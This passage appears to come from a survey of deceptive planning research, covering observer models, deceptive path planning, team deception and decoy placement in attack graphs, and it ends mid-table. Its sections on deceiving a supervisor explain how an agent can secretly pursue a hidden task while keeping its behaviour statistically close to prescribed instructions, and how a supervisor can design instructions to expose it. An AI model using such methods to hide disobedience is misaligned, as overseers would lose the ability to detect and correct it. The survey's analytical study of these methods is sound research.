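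Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced this idea in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to predict people's routes from examples of their behaviour. Many probability distributions fit any set of examples, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the examples show. On a map without randomness, routes of equal cost are then equally likely, and a route's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

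The entropy term also keeps the observer's inference well defined. If she expected perfect efficiency, a single detour would have zero probability under every goal, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the entropy bonus lets the model treat such detours as random mistakes.

There is good evidence that people travel roughly like this. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips kept out of the training data, their model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 72 per cent for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The study did not test how someone watching a driver guesses the destination.

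### Calculating what she believes

The planner calculates the observer's expectations by soft value iteration. For each goal G, it uses two formulas. The first gives the value of an action, where c is the cost, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is a possible next state:

Q_G(s, a) = −c(s, a) + γ × (average of V_G(s′), weighted by the transition probabilities)

The second gives the value of a state:

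V_G(s) = α × log of the sum over actions of e^(Q_G(s, a)/α)

This is called a soft maximum, because it is close to the value of the best action when α is small but gives the other actions some weight when α is larger. For each goal, the planner starts with a value of zero at the goal and a very low value everywhere else, then applies the two formulas repeatedly until the values stop changing. The observer expects an agent with goal G to take action a in state s with probability e^((Q_G(s, a) − V_G(s))/α).

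For example, suppose flying north from the windy cell costs 1. The cell to the north has a value of −2 for some goal, and the cells to the east and west have a value of −4. Ignoring the discount, the value of flying north is −1 + 0.8 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−4) = −3.4. If the drone's only alternative has a value of −4.4, the observer expects it to fly north with probability 0.73 when α is 1. She is almost certain it will fly north when α is 0.1, but the probability drops to 0.52 when α is 10.

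To get her belief in a goal after seeing part of a journey, the planner multiplies the probabilities of all the actions the agent has taken. Most of the terms cancel, as they did for Masters and Sardina, and leave:

belief in G ∝ prior for G × e^((V_G(current state) − V_G(starting state))/α)

The published formula omits the division by α that follows from the definitions. With equal priors, the omission changes how confident the observer is but not which goal she thinks most likely. At α = 1, the two versions are identical.

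The exponent serves the same purpose as Masters and Sardina's cost difference, but uses average costs to account for actions with uncertain results. The planner can again compute a heat map in advance, because the formula depends only on the agent's first and current states.

### Where the approximation comes in

The cancellation is exact only if every action has only one possible result and discounting is negligible. When outcomes are uncertain, the value of an action includes the average value of the states the agent might reach. To make the terms cancel, the planner has to replace this average with the value of the state the agent actually reaches. Savas and colleagues say the formula holds approximately when randomness has a limited effect on the agent's behaviour and the discount factor is close enough to one.

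Ziebart and colleagues introduced the approximation because the exact distribution over routes requires considering every combination of chance outcomes. On the 49 by 49 grid, three possible outcomes for each of the transition model's 19,208 rows would give 3^19,208 combinations. For deceptive planning, the main benefit of the approximation is that the observer's belief depends only on where the agent is.

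The drawback is that the observer can't distinguish what the agent did from what happened to it. Suppose a drone has two possible goals, one to the north-east and one to the north-west. It flies north, which suits both equally well, and the wind blows it east. An observer who saw which way it was steering should still think the goals equally likely, since the wind blows the same way whichever goal the drone has. The approximate formula treats the eastward movement as if the drone had chosen it. If the gust raises the value for the eastern goal by 1 and lowers the value for the western goal by 1, then with α = 1 the observer gives the eastern goal a probability of 0.88.

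A real observer might well make the same mistake, particularly if she can see where the drone is but not which way it is steering. However, Savas and colleagues don't measure how inaccurate the beliefs become as randomness increases. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* uses the same formula and also calls it an approximation.

### Turning beliefs into costs

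Once every state has a belief attached to it, the planner can give each state a cost, which is higher where the agent's position gives more away. There are two versions:

- For exaggeration, the cost is 1 plus the probability of the real goal minus the probability of the likeliest decoy. It ranges from 0, when the observer is sure of a decoy, to 2, when she is sure of the real goal.
- For ambiguity, the cost is the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals, counting each pair twice. It is 0 when all the goals are equally likely.

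The goals themselves cost nothing. On the 7 by 7 grid from the previous section, where the real goal is in the top left corner and the decoy in the top right, the costs are:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration cost | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Ambiguity cost | 1.99 | 1.93 | 1.52 | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.93 | 1.99 |

The planner adds up these costs over the whole journey. Going straight up the middle column and then left takes nine steps and has an exaggeration cost of 10.7. Going up column 5 takes 13 steps but has an exaggeration cost of only 6.5, because the agent spends most of the journey where the observer is confident it is heading for the decoy. The middle column has the lowest ambiguity cost, at 3.5. Minimizing each cost therefore reproduces the corresponding strategy on the same map.

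Savas and colleagues also include a parameter, γ_a, that controls how far the agent goes out of its way. They multiply the cost of each state by γ_a raised to the power of the fewest steps needed to reach it from the start, where γ_a is at most 1. If γ_a is 0.8, a cell ten steps away counts for about a tenth of its normal cost. This lowers the cost of long detours, because the cells they add are usually far from the start.

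When the real goal is far from the start, as it often is, setting γ_a below 1 also reduces the penalty for revealing that goal near the end of the journey. Anyone who cares most about that last stretch, as Masters and Sardina do, would do better to leave γ_a at 1.

### Two linear programs

The planner has to find the policy with the lowest total cost, rather than a single route, because it doesn't control where the wind takes the agent. Savas and colleagues do this with linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to limits on other weighted sums of those numbers. A linear program has no local minima that are worse than the best solution, so the solver finds the best policy overall for the given costs, which Dragan's gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do.

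The unknowns are the occupancy measure, the expected number of times the agent will take each action in each state. On the 49 by 49 grid, there are 19,208 of them. The first program minimises the sum of each state's cost multiplied by its expected visits. The constraints are:

- **No negative visits.** Every unknown must be zero or more.
- **Balance.** The expected number of times the agent leaves a state must equal the expected number of times it enters, counting the start of the journey as one entry into the starting state.
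- **Arrival.** The expected number of arrivals at the real goal must equal the highest probability with which any policy could reach it. The agent can arrive only once, because the journey ends there, so the expected number of arrivals is also a probability.

The balance constraints use the transition model to account for uncertain outcomes. If the agent tries to fly north from the windy cell twice on average, those attempts must produce an average of 1.6 arrivals in the cell to the north and 0.2 in each of the cells to the east and west. The arrival constraint also uses the transition model, both to count arrivals and to find the highest possible probability of arrival, which the planner calculates beforehand.

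The first program alone can produce policies that waste steps. The ambiguity cost is zero in the middle column of the grid, so the agent could walk up and down it repeatedly without increasing the total cost. The second program prevents this by minimising the expected number of steps. It keeps the first program's constraints and also requires the total cost to equal the minimum that the first program found. The agent therefore reaches its goal as quickly as it can without becoming less deceptive.

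The planner turns the solution into a policy by dividing the expected number of times the agent takes each action in a state by the expected number of times it takes any action there. If the agent expects to fly north from a cell 1.5 times and east 0.5 times, it flies north with probability 0.75. In states the agent never expects to visit, it picks an action at random.

Savas and colleagues' planner doesn't have to track the observer's belief, because their approximation fixes the belief for each state. This is simpler than planning over states and beliefs together, as Ornik and Topcu do. If the observer remembered that a gust had blown the drone off course, it could hold different beliefs about two drones in the same cell, and a single cost per cell would not be enough.

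*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of program against a different observer, an adversary who watches many journeys and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function that explains them. The paper adds a term to the program that steers the adversary towards any false conclusion, one particular false conclusion, or the belief that a real and a false reward explain the behaviour equally well. In simulations of a network defence problem, with algorithms rather than people as adversaries, all three kinds of deception kept at least 98 per cent of the reward that an honest policy would earn.

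### An observer who expects anything

Savas and colleagues show how the agent's route changes with α on a small grid with obstacles, where each step has a cost of 10. With α at 1 or less, the observer expects the agent to be very efficient, so it can mislead her just by avoiding cells on any shortest route to its real goal. With α at 5 or 6, she tolerates some inefficiency, and the agent has to move closer to the decoy to convince her. With α at 6 and γ_a at 0.8, it goes to the decoy first. With α at 20 or more, it takes a shortest route to its real goal and doesn't try to deceive her.

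An observer with loose expectations can be harder to fool, because a deceptive agent needs her to draw conclusions from its behaviour. If she expects every agent to wander at random whatever its goal, then any given partial route is equally likely under every goal, so her beliefs never change, even when the agent feints towards the decoy.

If all the goals stay equally likely, the agent goes straight to its goal. The exaggeration cost is then exactly 1 in every state outside the goals, so the total cost is the number of steps, and a shortest route minimises it. The ambiguity cost is 0 everywhere, so every policy that reaches the goal is equally good in the first program, and the second program picks the quickest.

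The step cost roughly determines where this happens. With four available moves, the entropy term is worth at most 1.39α per step. When α is above about 7.2, this can exceed the step cost of 10, so the observer expects the agent to prefer wandering to reaching its goal. The deceptive behaviour does not vanish immediately above this threshold. At α = 8, the ambiguous agent still keeps an equal horizontal distance from the two goals, and for longer than at lower values of α.

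### Tests with people

Savas and colleagues tested their method in two online studies. They compared it with Dragan's gradient descent and with the simplest of Masters and Sardina's strategies, going to a decoy first, but not with the stronger strategy of deleting truthful places. They tested only exaggeration because Dragan and colleagues had found it more deceptive than ambiguity.

In both studies, each participant saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of one path on a grid with obstacles. The participant then guessed the agent's goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each combination of method and cut-off point had 20 participants.

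The first study had 320 participants and two possible goals, and it compared four methods: linear programming, visiting the decoy first, gradient descent and an ordinary shortest path. The first two were significantly more deceptive than the other two. People guessed wrong about ten times as often with linear programming as with the shortest path, and about twice as often as with gradient descent. Linear programming showed no clear advantage over visiting the decoy first. Savas and colleagues hadn't predicted one, because the decoy was far from the real goal and the simpler strategy suited that map.

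This study had 320 participants in 16 groups, but the figures printed with its significance tests match an analysis of 240 participants in 12 groups, which is the design of the second study. The differences in the results are large enough that the overall finding probably doesn't depend on this discrepancy, but those test figures are hard to rely on.

The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. Savas and colleagues expected their method to beat both rivals. It beat the decoy strategy on every measure, but this was a weak comparison on this map because the decoy strategy picked the decoy nearest to the real goal, so its path was the same as an ordinary shortest path.

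The linear programming method and gradient descent did not differ significantly in how often people's first guess was wrong, or in how confident people were in wrong guesses. The linear programming method did better only on a third measure, which counted a participant as deceived if the real goal was neither their first nor their second guess. Savas and colleagues had asked participants for the second most likely goal to see how the nearby decoy affected their predictions. When second guesses were counted, the success of the other two methods fell sharply, while that of their linear programming method barely changed.

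If the observer has one assassin to send, her first guess decides where he goes, and the two methods did about equally well. The linear programming method protects the agent better when she has two.

The studies also have a limitation that affects all the methods. The researchers cut each path at a percentage of its own length, so a path that begins with a long detour can look deceptive at 25 and 50 per cent only because the agent is still on the detour. The participants' answers don't reflect the extra distance or how close the agent was to its goal when the participants identified that goal.

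The grids had no randomness, so every move took the agent to the intended cell. The studies therefore show that people find the paths misleading and that searching for the best overall policy can help when there are obstacles, but not whether people watching a drone in the wind form beliefs like those in the formula.

### A deadline in Manhattan

The one experiment with uncertain outcomes is a simulation on Manhattan's road network. Savas and colleagues used traffic speed data published by Uber to estimate how long each stretch of road takes to drive. They assumed that speeds follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that researchers often use for traffic.

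Each state combines a place with the time since the journey began, in steps of half a minute. An agent that leaves one junction at 12 minutes might reach the next at 13 minutes or at 13.5 minutes, each with some probability. A 30-minute limit multiplies the number of places by about 60, and a 40-minute limit by about 80. Because each state includes the time, it is easy to add a deadline. The planner requires the agent to reach its real goal within the time limit with a probability of at least 0.8, instead of requiring the highest possible chance of arrival.

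The agent had one real goal and one decoy. With a 30-minute limit, it drove the shortest route and didn't try to deceive, because a detour would have made it late too often. With a 40-minute limit, it crossed to the decoy's side of the network before turning towards its real goal. The agent couldn't plan this from average journey times alone, because a detour that averages 28 minutes could still miss a 30-minute deadline more than a fifth of the time if traffic varies a lot.

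The example shows that the method can handle a real map and a trade-off between deception and punctuality. It doesn't test the observer model, since nobody watched the routes. The randomness is also mild for a deceptive agent, because traffic can delay the car but can't change which street a turn leads to. Chance therefore never makes the car look as if it is heading somewhere it isn't.

### Deceiving a supervisor

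Some agents need to hide that they are disobeying instructions, rather than which of several places they are going to. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) considers a supervisor who gives an agent a policy to follow, while the agent secretly has a different task. The supervisor sees which states the agent passes through but not which actions it takes. In an uncertain environment, this gives the agent an excuse, because an unusual result might just be bad luck.

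Unlike the observer in path planning, the supervisor knows precisely what the agent should be doing, so the agent tries to make its journeys look statistically like those of an obedient agent. Karabag and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible journey, the planner divides its probability under the agent's policy by its probability under the prescribed policy and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the journey's probability under the agent's policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies produce the same journeys equally often, and infinite if the agent might do something that the prescribed policy never would.

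In one of their examples, the prescribed action leads to the agent's secret target one time in ten, and another action always leads there. The agent wants to reach the target with a probability of at least 0.2. If it always takes the other action, the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30. If it instead takes the prescribed action 89 per cent of the time and the other action 11 per cent of the time, it reaches the target with a probability of 0.89 × 0.1 + 0.11 ≈ 0.2, and the divergence is only 0.04.

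A low divergence protects the agent on a single journey, but the protection weakens over repeated journeys if the supervisor keeps records. Over n journeys, the chance that an obedient agent would reach the target at least as often as the disobedient one is at most about e^(−n × divergence). If the divergence is about 0.05, this bound is close to 1 after one journey, so the supervisor has learned almost nothing. It falls to about 1 per cent after 100 journeys, when bad luck is no longer a convincing explanation.

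The planner finds the best disguise using the same unknowns as before, the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The balance constraints are the same, and an arrival constraint sets the minimum chance of completing the secret task. The only change is the quantity to minimise, which is now the KL divergence. The problem is no longer a linear program because the divergence isn't a weighted sum of these unknowns. It is still convex, so any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall, and standard solvers can find it efficiently. The planner can also handle tasks more complicated than reaching a place, such as visiting A and then B, if it adds the agent's progress to the state.

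Both the agent and the supervisor know the transition model. The agent needs it to calculate the divergence, and the supervisor needs it to know what normal results look like. Karabag and colleagues mention earlier research that used samples to apply the same measure without a known model, but that research was about inferring rewards from behaviour.

The supervisor can also choose her instructions so that any agent that pursues the secret task will stand out. In a variant of the example, the agent needs to reach its target only one time in ten. If she prescribes the usual action, the agent can meet that goal by obeying. She does better to prescribe a third action that never leads to the target, because a single arrival there would then prove that the agent had disobeyed.

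Finding the best instructions is much harder than finding the best disguise. The supervisor has to account for the agent's best response to every policy she might prescribe, and the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may return instructions that are only locally best. Karabag and colleagues propose an algorithm that splits the problem into a smaller one for each state, but they can't prove that it converges. They also assume that the supervisor knows the agent's secret task and can design her instructions against it.

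## How can a team hide where it is sending its members?

Suppose a fleet of drones guards three warehouses. Tonight half the drones will go to the middle warehouse and half to the southern one, leaving the northern one unguarded. A gang watching the drones knows that the fleet always uses either this arrangement or one that leaves the southern warehouse unguarded. If the gang can tell which arrangement the fleet is using while the drones are still in the air, it knows where to break in.

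In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) study problems in which a large team must end up with a fixed fraction of its members at each site. The observer has a list of possible splits that includes the true one. She must be unsure which is true, because if she knew, she could prepare for it however the team moved. The split might come from a game such as Colonel Blotto, in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields.

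In Chen and colleagues' method, every drone follows the same policy, and the planner controls the team's density (the share of drones in each place) rather than each drone's route. The calculation is therefore the same size for 50 drones as for 5,000.

However, the planner controls the split only on average. If each drone goes to the middle or southern warehouse with probability 0.5, a fleet of ten splits evenly only about a quarter of the time. A fleet of 1,000 will almost always send between 450 and 550 drones to each. The method therefore suits large teams. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* instead plans over the agents' joint trajectories so that each agent can have its own goal.

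### What the observer expects for each split

As in Savas and colleagues' single-agent method, the observer expects the team to travel fairly efficiently, with some randomness. But the right fraction of the team has to arrive at each destination, so Chen and colleagues solve a convex program for each split on the list to find the behaviour the observer expects.

The unknowns are again the occupancy measure, x(s, a), which is now the expected number of times a team member takes action a in state s. The program minimises:

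sum over all s and a of x(s, a) × [c(s, a) + β × log π(a | s)]

Here c is the cost of the action, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, which is x(s, a) divided by the total for that state. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term lowers the total when the team's choices are more random. β sets how much inefficiency the observer expects, as α did for Savas and colleagues. The constraints balance arrivals and departures in every state and make the fraction arriving at each site match the split.

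Chen and colleagues prove that this program has a finite solution if some policy can achieve the split and every action costs at least β times the logarithm of the number of available actions. With four moves and β = 6, this condition requires a step cost of at least 8.3, and they set it to 10. If step costs are too low, the program may predict that the team wanders forever.

### Measuring deception

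The planner now has one predicted policy for each split, and it uses the KL divergence to measure how closely the team's journeys match each prediction. A low divergence means that the team behaves much as predicted. Karabag and colleagues used the same measure for an agent deceiving its supervisor, but they compared the agent's behaviour with the supervisor's instructions.

Chen and colleagues score exaggeration as the team's divergence from the prediction for the true split minus its divergence from the prediction for a decoy split. The score is high when the team looks much more like the decoy than the truth. For ambiguity, they minimize the largest of the divergences, so that the team stays close to every prediction.

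In an example with a single junction, the observer expects 80 per cent of the team to go left and 20 per cent to go right if the team is aiming for the true split, and the reverse if it is aiming for the decoy split. The table shows some of the team's options.

| Share of the team going right | Divergence from true prediction | Divergence from decoy prediction | Exaggeration score |
|---|---|---|---|
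| 20% | 0 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.39 |

An even split is the most ambiguous option, because any other division moves the team further from one of the predictions. Sending everyone right is the best exaggeration. Its score is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, because a right turn is four times as likely under the decoy prediction as under the true one.

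An observer can use a likelihood-ratio test to decide between two possible splits. She divides the probability of the movements she has seen under the first split by their probability under the second, and accepts the first split if the ratio is high enough. Among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, this one is the most likely to detect the first split when it is true. Chen and colleagues show that the expected logarithm of the ratio is the exaggeration score multiplied by the number of members she has watched.

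If ten drones all turn right, that outcome is about a million times (4^10) as probable under the decoy split as under the true split. If the team doesn't try to deceive, and eight drones go left and two go right, that outcome is 4,096 times as probable under the true split as under the decoy. A large team that doesn't try to deceive therefore reveals its true split quickly, even if the movements of any one member reveal little.

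The best exaggeration sends every drone right, which works because the test only compares the splits on the list with each other. If the decoy split were true, all ten drones would turn right only about 11 per cent of the time, and 100 drones would practically never all do so. An observer who also checked whether either split fitted the drones' movements would become suspicious. A team that sent 80 per cent of its members right would look exactly like a real decoy team, but it would score only 0.83, so the planner chooses the less believable option.

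The planner can calculate the score without listing every possible journey, because both predictions use the same transition probabilities, which cancel when it compares them. Each action then has a fixed reward, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the decoy prediction to its probability under the true one. At the junction, the reward is 1.39 for each right turn and −1.39 for each left turn.

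The rewards depend on what the drones try to do, not on where the wind takes them, so a gust that blows a drone off course does not count as evidence. This avoids the error in Savas and colleagues' approximation, which treats the effect of a gust as the drone's choice. But this method assumes the observer can see which way each drone is steering.

### Deceiving first, then travelling

Scoring the whole journey would cause a problem because some drones must reach the southern warehouse tonight, and the decoy split never sends any there. Their complete journeys therefore have probability zero under the decoy prediction, and the divergence from that prediction is infinite whatever the team does earlier.

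Chen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the journey into two phases. For the first T steps, the planner tries to make the team's behaviour as deceptive as possible. After that, the members take the quickest way to their sites. The researchers suggest setting T to a whole multiple of the shortest expected time the team needs to reach its final split. A larger T allows more deception but delays the team's arrival.

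To combine the phases in one problem, the planner makes a copy of the map for each of the T steps and one more for direct travel. With T set to 5 and four possible moves, a grid of 100 cells becomes 600 states and 2,400 unknowns. The planner also adds a small constant to the predicted probabilities, in case one of them is zero during the first phase.

For exaggeration, the planner solves one linear program for each decoy split and keeps the best solution. Each program finds a policy that maximizes deception reward in the first phase and minimizes travel time in the second, subject to the same balance constraints and the true arrival fractions. The programs are linear because the reward for each action doesn't depend on what the rest of the team does.

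To keep the team's destination ambiguous, the planner solves a single convex program. It adds a variable z that must be at least as large as the divergence from each prediction, and minimises z plus the expected number of steps in the second phase. One extra step per member therefore counts as much as one unit of divergence. Favouring secrecy over speed would require adding a weight to the objective.

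The solutions to all these programs are the best overall for the objectives Chen and colleagues chose. They contrast this with research on decoys in hypergames, games in which players have different beliefs about what game they are playing. They say hypergames are generally too hard to solve for large systems.

### A test on a grid and with people

Chen and colleagues tried the method on a 10 by 10 grid where every move succeeds. The whole team starts in one cell, and there are three sites. One split sends half the team to site 2 and half to site 3, and the other sends half to site 1 and half to site 2. It is unclear which split is the true one, because the text gives the first and a figure caption gives the second.

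When T is 5, the exaggerating team starts as if carrying out the decoy split, then turns towards its real sites. The ambiguous team stays on the only path that is reasonably plausible for both splits until the first phase ends.

They then tested these policies on people, recruiting 320 participants online. Three withdrew their consent, leaving 317. Each participant saw five paths sampled from one of four policies: the expected behaviour for the true split, the expected behaviour for the decoy split, exaggeration or ambiguity. After steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of each path, participants judged where the team was going. For each policy, the researchers told one group about the deception in advance and another only afterwards, which made eight conditions with about 40 people in each.

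Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their score was that rating if they identified both of the team's sites, half the rating if they identified one, and the negative of the rating if they identified neither. Low scores mean successful deception.

Both deceptive policies led to lower average scores than the expected behaviour for the true split, whether or not participants knew about the deception. Exaggeration led to the lowest scores, in line with Dragan and colleagues' result for a single robot. The difference was clearest before step 16. The deceptive phase lasted only five steps, so participants seem to have stayed misled for some time after the team turned towards its real sites. By the last step, participants could see the team at or near its sites, and scores were high in every condition.

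Chen and colleagues report averages and standard deviations but no significance tests. Both splits they tested divided the team equally between two sites, so participants had to work out only which site the team would leave empty, not how many members would go to each of the others. They never had to tell a 70–30 split from a 30–70 split, and five sampled paths would give only weak evidence of the difference.

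People who were warned about the deception did not score consistently higher or lower than people who weren't. Chen and colleagues had expected the warning to make the policies less effective because they thought people would second-guess themselves and score lower, but lower scores would mean that the deception was working better.

The researchers had also expected people to read the two honest policies equally well, but participants consistently scored higher on the paths to the true split's sites, which were closer to the start. These sites were also on the right of the screen, so participants might have preferred that side. The researchers repeated the experiment with the paths flipped horizontally, using data from 315 participants, and got similar results. This suggests that people favoured nearby sites rather than one side of the screen.

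They suggest that Masters and Sardina's last deceptive point could also explain the result. Only the paths to the decoy split's sites happen to pass near that point.

The real sites in the experiment were the ones people tended to guess anyway, yet the deceptive policies still lowered people's scores. A team bound for distant sites might be easier to hide. The planner does not account for people's tendency to guess certain sites, because the observer it models judges each split of the team only by how well it explains the team's movements.

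### When only one member has to succeed

Some teams don't need to divide their members in a particular way. In *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception* (2024), a supervisor gives each agent a policy to follow, but the agents secretly share another task. A central planner prepares the policies they will actually use, and each agent then acts on its own. These policies must give a high probability that at least one agent completes the secret task. Subject to that, the planner minimises the largest KL divergence between any agent's behaviour and the behaviour expected under the supervisor's policy.

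Karabag and colleagues' example shows why a larger team can hide its target more easily. The prescribed action leads to the secret target one time in ten. For a single agent to have a 90 per cent chance of getting there, its divergence from its instructions must be about 1.76. With twenty agents acting independently, each needs only about a 10.9 per cent chance for the team to have a 90 per cent chance that at least one arrives, and the divergence for each is about 0.0004. In a harder version of the problem, the supervisor removes some agents for their behaviour, and the planner must ensure the rest can still complete the task.

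### Placing decoys on an attack graph

In network security, the resources to allocate are often decoys. The defender places these false targets in a computer network, and an attacker moving through it may mistake them for real ones.

An attack graph describes the possible routes of an intrusion. Each state is a stage, such as control of a particular machine, and each action is an attack that leads to another stage. In a probabilistic attack graph, attacks can fail or have unexpected results, so the graph is an MDP. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense with Deception in Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender knows all the transition probabilities, the attacker's targets, and how much each target is worth to him. She has a fixed list of places for decoys and a limited budget for making the decoys look valuable. She can also raise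 the cost of some attack actions. The attack ends when the attacker reaches a real target or a decoy.

The attacker plans his best route after the defender has made her choices, so her problem contains his. Ma and colleagues consider two types of attacker. A rational attacker always takes the action with the highest expected reward. His problem is a linear program, and Ma and colleagues replace it with the conditions that any best solution must satisfy. This combines the two problems into one that a standard solver can handle.

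A boundedly rational attacker chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities that follow the same kind of exponential rule as the traveller's in Savas and colleagues' observer model. For this attacker, the program alternates between two steps. It adjusts his policy so that he reaches a decoy more often, whether or not he would choose to behave that way. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the decoy values within the budget that bring his actual behaviour closest to that policy. This finds only a locally best design, so Ma and colleagues recommend trying several starting points.

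In Ma and colleagues' first example, the attacker reaches the real target 60 per cent of the time if the defender spends nothing on decoys. With a budget of 3, the design for a boundedly rational attacker reduces this to 8.6 per cent. They also tested each design against the type of attacker it wasn't meant for. The table shows the defender's score, which is the probability that the attacker reaches a decoy, with later arrivals discounted.

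| Problem | Design made for | Against a rational attacker | Against a boundedly rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack graph | Rational attacker | 0.654 | 0.444 |
| Attack graph | Boundedly rational attacker | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| 6 by 6 grid | Rational attacker | 0.433 | 0.321 |
| 6 by 6 grid | Boundedly rational attacker | 0.431 | 0.388 |
| 10 by 10 grid | Rational attacker | 0.476 | 0.469 |
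| 10 by 10 grid | Boundedly rational attacker | 0.476 | 0.472 |

On the attack graph, the design for a rational attacker loses about a third of its score against a less careful one. It gives one decoy a value of 1.218 and allocates nothing to the other, because one attractive decoy is enough to change a perfect planner's route. A less careful attacker at the same fork chooses almost evenly between the path to the decoy and the path to the real target. *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2023), an earlier version of the work, also assumes that an attacker with two equally good plans picks the one the defender prefers, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

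The design for a boundedly rational attacker gives both decoys a value of 1.313 and works just as well against a rational attacker as the design made for one. It uses more than twice as much of the budget but stays within it. A defender who isn't sure how rational her attacker is should probably use this design.

Choosing good places for decoys can matter more than choosing their values. On the 6 by 6 grid, moving the two possible decoy sites raised the defender's score from 0.388 to 0.699. With the original sites, letting her also increase the cost of some attack actions raised it only to 0.394. The method assumes that someone has already chosen the sites. Ma and colleagues note that choosing the best combination from a longer list is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

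The grids have only 36 and 100 cells. The solver for a rational attacker took 0.17 seconds on the smaller grid and 0.89 seconds on the larger, while the alternating method took about 9 minutes and 35 minutes. The earlier version reports 23 seconds and 186 seconds for the alternating method on grids of the same sizes, with the same model of processor. The timings therefore depend heavily on details other than grid size, and they are a poor guide to how the method would perform on a large company's network.

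### Traps and fake targets

Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs*, also choose where the decoys go. (This is Abhishek Kulkarni, not the Kulkarni who worked on k-ambiguous plans.) In their model, the attacker and defender take turns, and every action has only one possible result. The defender knows the whole game, but the attacker doesn't know that decoys exist.

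The defender has two kinds of decoy, which correspond to hiding the true and showing the false in Bell and Whaley's theory. A trap looks like an ordinary part of the network, such as a security flaw that she has fixed but left looking usable. A fake target looks like something worth attacking, such as a false data server. Either kind stops the attacker when he reaches it.

To find out where the defender needs decoys, the program works backwards from the real targets. It marks every situation from which the attacker can move to a target, and every situation where it is the defender's turn and all her moves lead to a marked one. It repeats this until nothing is left to mark. A situation's rank is the round in which the program marks it, and the attacker can force his way to a target within that many moves. The defender can win from an unmarked situation without deception, but from a marked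 one she can win only if the attacker runs into a decoy.

The program then predicts the attacker's moves by recalculating the ranks as he sees them, counting fake targets as real. It assumes that he always moves to a situation with a lower rank. The defender may use only moves that the attacker would find reasonable, so that the attacker doesn't become suspicious. Kulkarni and colleagues do not model what the attacker would do after discovering the deception.

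Against this attacker, fake targets are always at least as good as traps in the same places. Suppose he is three moves from a real server and one move from a fake one. He goes for the fake server because it is closer, whereas a trap in the same place would catch him only if it were on his way.

This advantage disappears if the attacker chooses at random among all the actions that still allow him to win. A nearby fake target then no longer changes his choices, so fake targets and traps protect the same situations. Decoys also never protect more situations against him than against the predictable attacker, and sometimes protect fewer. For a similar reason, Savas and colleagues' observer was harder to mislead when she expected agents to wander.

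Kulkarni and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to place the decoys. It tries a fake target in every possible place, keeps the one that protects the most situations, and repeats this for each remaining fake target. It then places the traps in the same way. Under certain conditions, the result protects at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) as many situations as the best possible placement.

One such condition is that two decoys together protect only the situations that at least one of them would protect alone. This condition often fails. For example, if an attacker can leave a room by either of two equally short routes, a trap on one route may not catch him, but traps on both will. The algorithm still works in such cases, but its guarantee no longer holds.

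Choosing fake targets one at a time can miss the best pair, as happened in one randomly generated game. The best single fake target protected 75 per cent of the situations that the attacker could otherwise have won from, and adding the best second one raised this to 79.2 per cent. A different pair would have protected 80.6 per cent, though its better member protected only 68.1 per cent alone. The loss was small, but Kulkarni and colleagues picked this game and three others because the results were interesting, so these games don't show how large the loss usually is.

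The main example is a game in which a cat guards two pieces of cheese from a mouse on a 7 by 7 grid. The grid has 45 open cells, so there are 45 × 45 × 2 = 4,050 situations, counting the cat's position, the mouse's position and whose turn it is. To place two decoys, the algorithm solved 43 games for the first and 42 for the second, instead of one for each of the 903 possible pairs. Traps worked best close to the real cheese, where the mouse's routes come together. The first fake cheese worked best in the middle of the grid, where it could draw the mouse away from the real cheese.

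Kulkarni and colleagues say that the running time grows in proportion to the size of the game times the square of the number of decoys, but this leaves out the number of places the algorithm has to try for each decoy. For two decoys, their formula implies about as much work as solving four games, but the algorithm solved 85. On an open 20 by 20 grid with two pieces of cheese, placing two decoys would mean solving 795 games, each with 320,000 situations.

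## What is the model used for, and what fails when it is wrong or missing?

All the methods described so far must be given information before the agent moves. The table lists this information for each method. The last two methods deceive an attacker who moves through the defender's network, so for them the right-hand column describes the attacker.

| Method | Environment | Possible goals | Observer |
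|---|---|---|---|
| Masters and Sardina: paths on a map | Every road and its cost | The real destination and the decoys | That she compares travel costs |
| Dragan and colleagues: robot movements | The cost of any movement, and the obstacles | The real goal and the decoys | That she expects low-cost movements |
| Kulkarni and colleagues: k-ambiguous plans | The preconditions and effects of every action | The list of candidate goals | What she sees after each action |
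| Ornik and Topcu: belief-induced rewards | Transition probabilities | The beliefs she might hold | How her belief changes, and how it affects the agent's reward |
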